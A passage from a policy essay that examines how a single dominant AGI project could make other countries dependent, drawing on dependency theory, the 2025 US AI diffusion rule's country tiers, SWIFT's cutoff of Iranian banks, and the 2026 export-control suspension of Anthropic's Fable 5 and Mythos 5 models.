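The two columns cover different sets of companies, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. In the later census, Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Neither census counts the chips in each region, and both miss many private data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. Counting chips would therefore probably show more inequality between countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance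 and China about 15 percent.

A state can also host a data centre without controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* finds that American companies operate 48 percent, by investment value, of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Hawkins and colleagues find that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have sovereignty if it requires domestic ownership as well as a domestic site. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet in the 2023 census the only AI chip its public cloud offered was a 2017 model.

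AI use follows a different pattern. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South use generative AI. The gap has grown since the second half of 2025, when the figures were 24.7 and 14.1 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. But the United States ranked 21st, with 31.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent, although the 2023 census had found no AI chips in its public cloud. The measure counts an occasional chatbot user the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, so it is a poor measure of how much a country depends on the technology. It does suggest that a country can have widespread use without control over production, as Cardoso would have expected.

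### When the rules forbid catching up

South Korea and Taiwan are the usual counterexamples to dependency theory. Both were poor in the 1950s and became rich while trading heavily with the United States and Japan. Singer later admitted that in 1949–50 it had been difficult to foresee how much newly industrialising countries would export. South Korea and Taiwan bought foreign technology and learned to improve on it. Taiwan's state research institute licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from Micron in 1983.

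This is a strong objection to Frank, but it is much weaker if the project's rules forbid excluded countries from using the same strategy. Prebisch wrote that industrial technique was "at the disposal of those with the capacity and perseverance to assimilate it". An excluded country might have both and still be unable to train a frontier model without losing its good standing. It could catch up in shipbuilding or medicine with the project's help, but not in AI itself. The Forethought draft would include South Korea in the project but initially exclude Taiwan.

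Bill Warren, a Marxist economist, argued in the 1970s that foreign capital was industrialising poor countries and that their governments could bargain for a growing share of the gains. His first claim would still hold under a monopoly. An API that diagnosed illnesses cheaply would help patients whoever owned it, and local businesses could build on it. But his claim about bargaining would be much weaker. A foreign car factory trains local engineers and managers, who can later work for a competitor or start one. An API's customers learn far less about how to make the model, and the ban would stop them from using what they learned to build a rival at the frontier.

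The evidence that commodity exporters' terms of trade decline is disputed. Critics pointed out that falling shipping costs could explain part of the decline in Prebisch's figures, and that manufactured goods had improved in quality. Singer thought later research had largely answered these objections, but in his own data the size of the decline depends heavily on the dates chosen. Commodities other than oil lost 32 percent of their value relative to manufactures between 1957 and February 1982, but only 14 percent between the averages for 1957–60 and 1978–81. A ban on AI training would not settle what happens to the price of copper. The project might also sell its AI very cheaply, in which case a copper exporter's terms of trade would improve while its dependence deepened.

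The other remaining criticism is that dependency theory is vague. If dependent countries can stagnate, as Frank thought, or industrialise, as Cardoso thought, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. In *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, Cardoso complained that people had reduced it to simple opposites such as development and dependency. He avoided this by studying each country's history, but that makes prediction harder. A ban would at least give the theory a specific cause to test. If Brazilian companies kept catching up in aircraft but stopped catching up in AI at the training threshold, the project's rules would be the obvious explanation.

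## Sorting countries into classes of access

A single project would have to decide which countries could have its chips and models, and on what terms. The United States tried to make such decisions in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with an export rule that put every country into one of three groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the diffusion rule, is still the fullest attempt to rank countries by how much AI they may have. The bureau licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, and its authority also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so it could regulate a sale from Taiwan to Poland.

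### Three groups and a cap

The top group contained 18 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau chose places whose governments worked to keep advanced technology from leaking to adversaries, and whose firms it expected to use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. All eight countries that would join the United States as founders under Forethought's draft were in this group.

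The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The bureau would normally refuse applications to export to them. Every other country was in the middle group. India, Israel, Brazil and Poland could each install chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. The bureau would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse any beyond it.

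A chip's processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The cap of 790,000,000 therefore equals about 49,900 H100s, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds to 50,000. A country that bought chips with twice the processing performance would have reached the cap with half as many.

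If one data centre held all 49,900 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. It would need about 19 months to reach 10^27, the threshold at which Forethought's draft would require permission. A middle-group country could therefore have trained respectable models while falling further behind the leaders, which was roughly what the bureau intended. Forethought's draft would be stricter about chips, since it would stop non-members from buying even one H100.

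### Ways past the cap

The cap applied only to buyers without special status, and the rule gave several ways to get more.

| Route | Limit in processing performance | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small customer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A middle-group country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
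| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The exemption for small customers suited universities and hospitals. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. A company from any country outside the bottom group could apply to become a "national validated end user", which meant meeting American requirements on cybersecurity, staff, ownership and supply chains. The company's allowance rose every quarter, but the bureau set it about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

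According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sold to approved companies did not count towards a country's cap. One such company could therefore have acquired more than six times as many chips as all the country's ordinary licensed buyers combined. The cap would hardly have mattered for a country with a company that Washington trusted. But the company would have depended on American approval for its chips, and the country's government could not have replaced them if the company lost that approval.

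Companies based in the United States or the top group could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere with a single authorisation. In return, they could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power in countries outside the top group and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 of them in India.

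The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would require a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for recipients outside the top group. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. But it also applied to closed models that foreigners had trained on American-designed chips, so an Indian company could have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a customer in Brazil.

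API access faced no new restrictions, so people in the middle group could have used the best American models over the internet, but their governments and companies could not have held the weights. Forethought's draft offers non-members much the same arrangement.

### Why Washington wanted it, and who objected

The bureau worried mainly about China. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips that they couldn't buy at home, and a thief who copied a model's weights once could send them anywhere. The bureau also thought that the next generation of models would make it considerably easier to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The White House had the broader aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". This aim is harder to defend on security grounds, because a well-guarded data centre in Warsaw that ran French models would have posed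 no danger to the United States, even though it would not have served that aim.

The list put ten members of the European Union in the top group and left out the other 17. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names these as the three Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Luxembourg and Portugal. Luxembourg and Portugal were founding members of NATO. Members of the Parliament complained that the tiers would damage the EU's single market, and the rule's text supports their complaint. A German company that had certified its purchase could not have passed its chips to a Polish one without American permission, although goods are supposed to move freely between the two countries.

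The European Commission responded the same day. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that the rule could undermine the three countries' AI industries. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears that the controls would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

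American companies were at least as hostile, since they stood to lose sales. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* quotes Nvidia calling the rule "sweeping overreach" and lists the US Semiconductor Industry Association among the protesters.

### Deals in place of a list

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. No country reached its cap, so the episode is good evidence of how a dominant supplier might rank its customers and how they would react, but it can't show what the limits would have done to anyone's economy. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the Commerce Department's view that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed diplomatic relations. The official in charge promised instead to share the technology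 with "trusted foreign countries", which still implied a ranking, though the government no longer made it public.

Much of the old text also survived. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) says that the most advanced chips were still subject to a worldwide licence requirement in January 2026, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still included the exemption for favoured countries in August. The bureau had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement against most destinations. A later government might be able to revive part of the system by resuming enforcement.

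In early 2026 the administration drafted a replacement. According to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2026), foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the administration considered requiring either security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centres. The second option would have let a country buy greater access with investment that did nothing to keep chips safe. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

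Meanwhile, the administration made separate deals and set up Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. It lifted the chip restrictions on the EU, and in August 2025 the two sides issued a joint statement. The Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* says the EU would buy $40 billion of AI chips and adopt American security standards to prevent technology leaks. The 17 countries regained access, and the EU accepted conditions that apply to all its members.

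The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did better in some ways. In July 2026 the bureau moved it into the country group that gets the most favourable treatment under general American export rules, although it belongs to none of the four international export-control regimes. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that even after this change, only UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight named American ones could receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval of the Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, would lapse after 270 days unless they became American companies, a term the rule did not define. The eight American companies had no such deadline.

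One reason the bureau gave for the promotion was that the UAE had helped advance American interests in a military operation, Epic Fury. The UAE may well have had its own reasons to help, but other governments could reasonably conclude that supporting the United States in a war would help their next application for chips. Dependence can turn into subordination in this way without anyone making a threat.

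The administration's main programme for friendly countries, the American AI Exports Program, selects sellers. US companies form consortia that offer everything from hardware and data to models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials promote the packages they choose, which may also get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance, according to Pillsbury (2026). The programme had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the government chose 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for super intelligence.

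A government that bought a whole package would get a working system quickly but might later struggle to replace any one part. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. If most of the deals would have happened anyway, the programme has added little to American leverage so far.

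### From chips to models

During 2026 the government also began to influence who could use particular models. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It extended access to organisations in about fifteen countries. At that stage the company drew up the list itself, and a foreign bank or power company could apply to it as a customer.

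By July the government had to approve both this list and the one for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays this from CNBC's sources and notes that the White House called participation voluntary. Members of the government's "trusted partner" programme could use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes high demand for membership and confusion about how the programme works.

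The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not published it by mid-October. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left and right wanted it released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

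Britain had already run into this problem. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had been testing leading companies' models before release under voluntary arrangements. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, explaining that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already limited its new model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to add foreign partners as quickly as possible.

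Under the diffusion rule, British organisations that met the security conditions could have received the weights of American frontier models without a licence. Twenty months later, Britain's testers had to wait for a model that American organisations were already using, though Britain had done nothing to cause the change. The delay might be short, and there is a reasonable case for letting a country protect its own networks before a model that can attack them spreads.

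Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "capability tiering" for giving different countries different versions of the same AI. It compares the practice with arms exports, where allies have sometimes received less advanced weapons than the United States keeps for itself. But a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, while the supplier of a hosted model can weaken it, monitor its users or withdraw it at any time.

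### Competing for promotion

Ranking countries lets the supplier seek concessions in return for a higher tier, while giving up very little itself. If Estonia and Latvia both want to attract data centres, each gains by reaching a higher tier before the other, so each has a reason to offer Washington slightly more. Part of the benefit is an advantage over a neighbour, which disappears if both move up. They might do better by agreeing to offer nothing, but either could gain by breaking the agreement. The tiers also weaken larger alliances, since the ten EU members in the top group already had most of what the other 17 wanted. The Commission did protest on behalf of the 17, so such divisions aren't inevitable.

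A country can also move up a class and then find that the criteria have changed. Under a rule published in January 2025, the bureau would normally have refused to license advanced chips for China. Exactly a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, case by case. The United States would receive a 25 percent payment on the sales under the bargain behind this change, according to Covington. Poland had no say in the change, which let its rivals in China apply for better chips, and Britain had no say in the decision to put its testers second. The EU had negotiated for seventeen months and promised to buy $40 billion of chips, but when Anthropic suspended foreign access to two models on government orders in June 2026, Virkkunen again insisted that Europe was "not a security risk", as The Star's *EU tech chief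 says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports.

With published tiers, a government at least knows what it must do to move up. The diffusion rule was fairer to outsiders than the trusted-partner list in that it set out numbers for three years and invited comments. Chicago Policy Review argues that allies need to know what determines their level of access, when the United States may restrict it and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. Forethought's draft would answer the first question fairly well. But the project could change its criteria too, so a non-member would still depend on decisions it had no part in.

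A treaty among several governments would probably change more slowly than rules that one American agency can rewrite. In another respect, outsiders would be worse off than in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied against the rule because it wanted to sell to the restricted countries. The project's members would also earn money from foreign customers, but no rival could take that business, so they would lose much less by keeping a country in a lower tier.

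## Cutting a country off from a technology service

A supplier that can move a country to a lower tier can also stop serving it. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a few governments can do this to almost any country while most can't do it at all. Hirschman, and later Keohane and Nye, had mainly studied which of two countries needed the other more. Farrell and Newman look instead at the networks that carry payments, data and goods among all countries, and argue that a government gains power by controlling the points that most of the traffic passes through.

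### How networks end up with hubs

A new user of a network tends to join at a point that already has many connections, because it can reach the most people from there. These points grow busier, and eventually a user has little reason to leave one unless many others leave too. Farrell and Newman call these points hubs, and most of the important ones are in rich countries, particularly the United States.

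The main example is SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s banks used telegrams and telex, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank now called Citibank built its own system and hoped to profit from it. Its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on that system, so they founded SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative near Brussels. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016. Banks came to depend on this Belgian cooperative instead of an American company.

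European regulators deepened this dependence by trying to make access to SWIFT fairer. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to admit institutions it had been turning away. More of them joined, which made any alternative less useful. A duty to sell AI to every country on fair terms could have the same effect. It would protect customers from arbitrary refusal for as long as the project's members respected it, but it would also give the project more customers who could not easily leave.

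### Watching traffic and refusing service

A government with authority over a hub can use the hub in two ways. It can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

| Condition | To watch traffic | To refuse service |
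|---|---|---|
| The network | Most traffic goes through one or a few hubs | The same, and users have no comparable way round them |
| Authority over the hub | Physical access, or legal power over whoever runs it | Legal power over whoever runs it; states that share this power may have to agree |
| Institutions at home | Agencies and laws that can collect or demand data | Agencies and laws that can make a company turn customers away |

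Governments first sought access to SWIFT's records to monitor payments. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for them, and SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. SWIFT supplied data secretly for years. When the programme became public, European politicians protested, but most of their governments quietly accepted it as long as the Americans shared what they found.

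The United States could use the internet to watch foreign users but could not easily deny them service. Its intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American companies and cables. But the government had largely committed itself to keeping online business free of its control, and few laws allowed it to make those companies drop foreign users. It also believed that an open internet was good for American business. Farrell and Newman therefore expected the chokepoint effect in finance but not online. They added that domestic institutions can change when a government sees a new threat.

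A hosted AI model suits both uses, because customers send their documents and questions to the supplier's computers. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A trade ministry that used the model to prepare for talks with Washington would therefore have left its drafts with an American company for a month. There is no public evidence that American officials read such material, but the ministry would have to trust that they wouldn't, or keep its most sensitive work off the model.

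### Iran's banks and SWIFT

Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance its nuclear programme. The next month a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union, which had its own worries about the programme, banned this service in March. SWIFT then disconnected the banks and called the step unprecedented.

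Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The loss of SWIFT was only one cause. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Some trade continued through more awkward arrangements, such as Turkey paying for Iranian gas in lira, which Iran used to buy gold. Still, Iran's negotiators made reconnecting its banks to SWIFT a priority, and the 2015 nuclear agreement included it.

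In 2018 President Trump withdrew from that agreement and threatened to have the banks cut off again. This time the EU objected. Farrell and Newman thought that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition, since SWIFT is in Belgium. But in 2018 SWIFT gave way to the threat of American sanctions, though it said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Iran's oil exports fell from over 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million within about 18 months, though American pressure on buyers probably caused most of the fall.

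Iran made no new agreement after the second cutoff, and went on to enrich uranium far beyond the limits of the old one. The same chokepoint had helped bring Iran to an agreement the first time. European support may explain some of the difference, as may the fact that by 2018 Iran had already traded concessions for relief and then lost it.

The second cutoff also suggests that allies inside a single AGI project might not be able to restrain its strongest member. If the project had its headquarters in The Hague but most of its data centres and engineers in the United States, an American order could stop the service even if the other governments objected.

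### A prosecutor's email and a refinery's data

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the court's sanctioned official.

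Both accounts can be largely true, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. They don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court decided to end his service. Either way, the court saw enough danger to plan a move to German open-source office software later that year.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its email and data soon after the EU put Nayara under sanctions. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required this, and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the service within days. India had no part in the EU's decision, but one of its large refineries lost service because its office software supplier also did business in Europe. A cautious supplier may cut off customers even when no government has asked it to.

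### The suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary pre-release security tests for the most advanced AI models. A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected cybersecurity partners. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

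Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the same department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Irish Times reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's other models remained available.

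The US government cited national security after hearing of an alleged way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the problem was minor and that models already on the market could do the same things. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models.

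OpenAI's comparable models remained for sale, which made the order look selective. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration said the order had nothing to do with that dispute.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the United States lacked the institutions to make its internet companies refuse service for political ends. Existing export law was enough to do this for AI, at least when the company chose to obey first and dispute the matter later.

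Allied governments learned of the export controls at the same time as everyone else. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, complained about the controls (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the G7 summit in France the following week, Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies. An American official called the request "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report relayed by Human Events (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. President Macron of France said his country wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026, for both leaders' remarks).

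OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at the government's request, to only about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including partners abroad. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by then a White House official was insisting that companies needed no permission. If that is right, a foreign customer who lost access would have no official decision to appeal.

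The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to important new models and significant computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

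Foreign governments got no such commitments. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners when the controls ended. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had been able to test an earlier version for vulnerabilities.

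Washington asked nothing of Britain or France in return for restoring Fable, so the suspension is evidence of their dependence but not of their subordination. It also showed them how quickly Washington could carry out a threat if it chose to make one.

### What a cutoff costs the supplier

Some of the harm from a cutoff falls on the country that orders it. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said that businesses can't rely on something that could be switched off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, expected customers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google too, and thought this would help open models. More than 170 technology executives signed a letter warning that the export ban took the best tools away from people who defend computer networks.

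These were predictions, and the suspension was too short to test them. Investors seem to have expected it to end soon. Axios points out that AI companies often lose money on their newest models at first, so a brief suspension may have saved Anthropic some money. Several outlets thought industry criticism had persuaded the administration to retreat, but The Next Web notes that this was their analysis, not an official explanation.

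Customers can also look for other suppliers, and Farrell and Newman expect them to do so more as governments use hubs more aggressively. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and resumed them in July after agreeing to pay a billion-dollar fine and replace its leadership. The ban succeeded in coercing ZTE, but it also seems to have made the Chinese government rethink its reliance on foreign chips, which made China a more independent rival to the United States.

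China had the money and the home market to do this. Europe's response to the SWIFT dispute was much less successful. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a payment channel called INSTEX so that their companies could trade with Iran without American interference. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Companies that sold far more to America than to Iran had little reason to risk using it. Replacing a supplier is even harder when the replacement has to match frontier AI. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 percent.

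### How often coercion works

Sanctions fail more often than they succeed. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 attempts since the First World War and counted 34 percent as at least partly successful. About half succeeded when the country imposing them wanted only a modest change of policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

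Pape's standard is strict, because sanctions can contribute to a result that they don't achieve alone. A larger problem with both counts as evidence about power is that they leave out threats that succeeded without sanctions. A government that expects a sanction to hurt will often give in to the threat, while many of the counted cases involve governments that had already decided to resist. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that American economic threats often won concessions before any sanctions began.

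Even a list of threats would leave out governments that quietly drop a policy because they can guess how the supplier would react. If a country depended on the project's AI, this could be the most common form of subordination, and it would be very hard to count. The low success rate of sanctions is therefore only weak reassurance, though it does suggest that countries can often refuse very large demands.

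### If there were only one supplier

Most of these limits depend on customers having alternatives. When Fable went offline, a French company could use another Anthropic model, one from OpenAI or a Chinese open-weight model. Under a monopoly, it could use an old downloaded model or one that stayed below the training threshold. It could also keep its data in a form other systems can read and keep some staff who can work without AI. These precautions would make a cutoff easier to survive but wouldn't replace the service the country had lost.

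A project that cut a country off would still lose that country's payments. In the earlier bargaining example, a country pays 65 for access worth 200 when its best alternative is worth 70. If the project stops serving it, the country falls back on that alternative and each side loses 65. The country loses almost half of the 135 it had been keeping, while a project with a hundred such customers loses 1 percent of its revenue. The country would probably come back, because nobody else could serve it.

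If the project gave a non-member free access, it would lose no revenue by cutting that country off. Lost revenue is one of the few things that discourage a supplier from using this power, so a non-member might be safer paying a fair price or supplying something the members would miss.

The project could also target its cutoffs more precisely than the Commerce Department did in June, when Anthropic had to disconnect Americans because it couldn't tell who was foreign. A project that sold access country by country could cut off one customer without disrupting the others, so fewer people at home would complain. Members' own companies might still object if they had factories or suppliers in that country, but this limit would protect large trading economies much better than small ones.

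Disagreement among the members could be a stronger protection. The governors in Forethought's draft vote on good standing, so a country with friends among them might keep its access. This would work best if several founders held copies of the model weights and could run the service themselves. SWIFT's European owners could not protect Iran's banks in 2018, partly because the owners needed the American market. The other founders of an AGI project might likewise be unable to protect a country if they relied on the United States for chips.

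A government that saw its independence at stake might also accept the loss of AI, much as Iran kept its nuclear programme going through years of lost trade. But Iran could still sell some oil and run its own hospitals. A state that had let the project's AI take over most of its administration would find defiance much harder, especially if the demand was small. The members might therefore get more from a series of small demands than from one large one, and a government that met each of them might never be cut off.

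## Why states join a dominant club on poor terms

Governments sometimes join an organisation knowing that membership will expose them to pressure of this kind. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber attributes this to "go-it-alone power". A group of states has this power over another country if the group can set up a new arrangement without that country and still benefit. Once the group goes ahead, the country can't return to its old situation. It must join or stay outside, and it may join even though it would have preferred that the arrangement had never been created.

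### Joining without gaining

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's situation was worth 100 to it before its main trading partners formed a club. The country might respond in three ways.

| | Before the club | Outside the club | Inside the club | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant joiner | 100 | 60 | 80 | Joins, and ends up 20 worse off |
| Eager joiner | 100 | 60 | 130 | Joins, and ends up 30 better off |
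| Refuser | 100 | 90 | 80 | Stays outside, and ends up 10 worse off |

Economists usually assume that a government that freely signs an agreement expects to gain from it. Gruber agrees only that the government expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. Reluctant and eager governments both sign, so we can't tell from a signature whether the club has helped the government that signed.

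A club can also offer worse terms if staying outside is unpleasant. The reluctant joiner would accept any offer above 60, the value it places on staying outside. If the club could lower that value to 30, the country would accept an offer of 35.

Gruber's best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 1988 the United States and Canada signed a trade agreement that gave Canadian companies an advantage over Mexican ones in the American market, and in 1990 Mexico asked for an agreement of its own. Gruber argues that Mexico's leaders would have preferred the earlier situation, in which neither Canada nor Mexico had special access. Canada then entered the talks largely to protect the advantage it had just won, and nobody had to threaten either country to get it to take part.

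The preferences of Mexico's leaders are hard to establish. President Carlos Salinas was already opening the economy, and he approached Washington after finding European investors more interested in eastern Europe, so he may have been eager to join. Gruber's theory establishes that a state can join and still lose, but showing that a particular state did so requires separate evidence.

### How each new member adds to the pressure

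In *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993), the economist Richard Baldwin explained why such clubs tend to grow. When a trade bloc deepens, companies outside it lose sales to competitors inside, and they lobby their governments to join. Governments that face little domestic resistance join first. The bloc then covers a larger market, companies in the remaining countries lose more, and another government joins. The refuser in the table stays outside because its position there is worth 90. If several neighbours joined and that value fell to 75, it would join too, even though the terms had not improved.

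Baldwin's main example was western Europe. In 1986 the members of the European Community agreed to create a single market. Between 1989 and 1992 Austria, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Norway all applied for membership, which most of them had avoided for decades. The end of the Cold War also mattered, since it made membership easier to reconcile with neutrality. But Switzerland and Norway stayed out after Swiss voters rejected a closer economic arrangement in 1992 and Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1994.

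### The price of entry to the WTO

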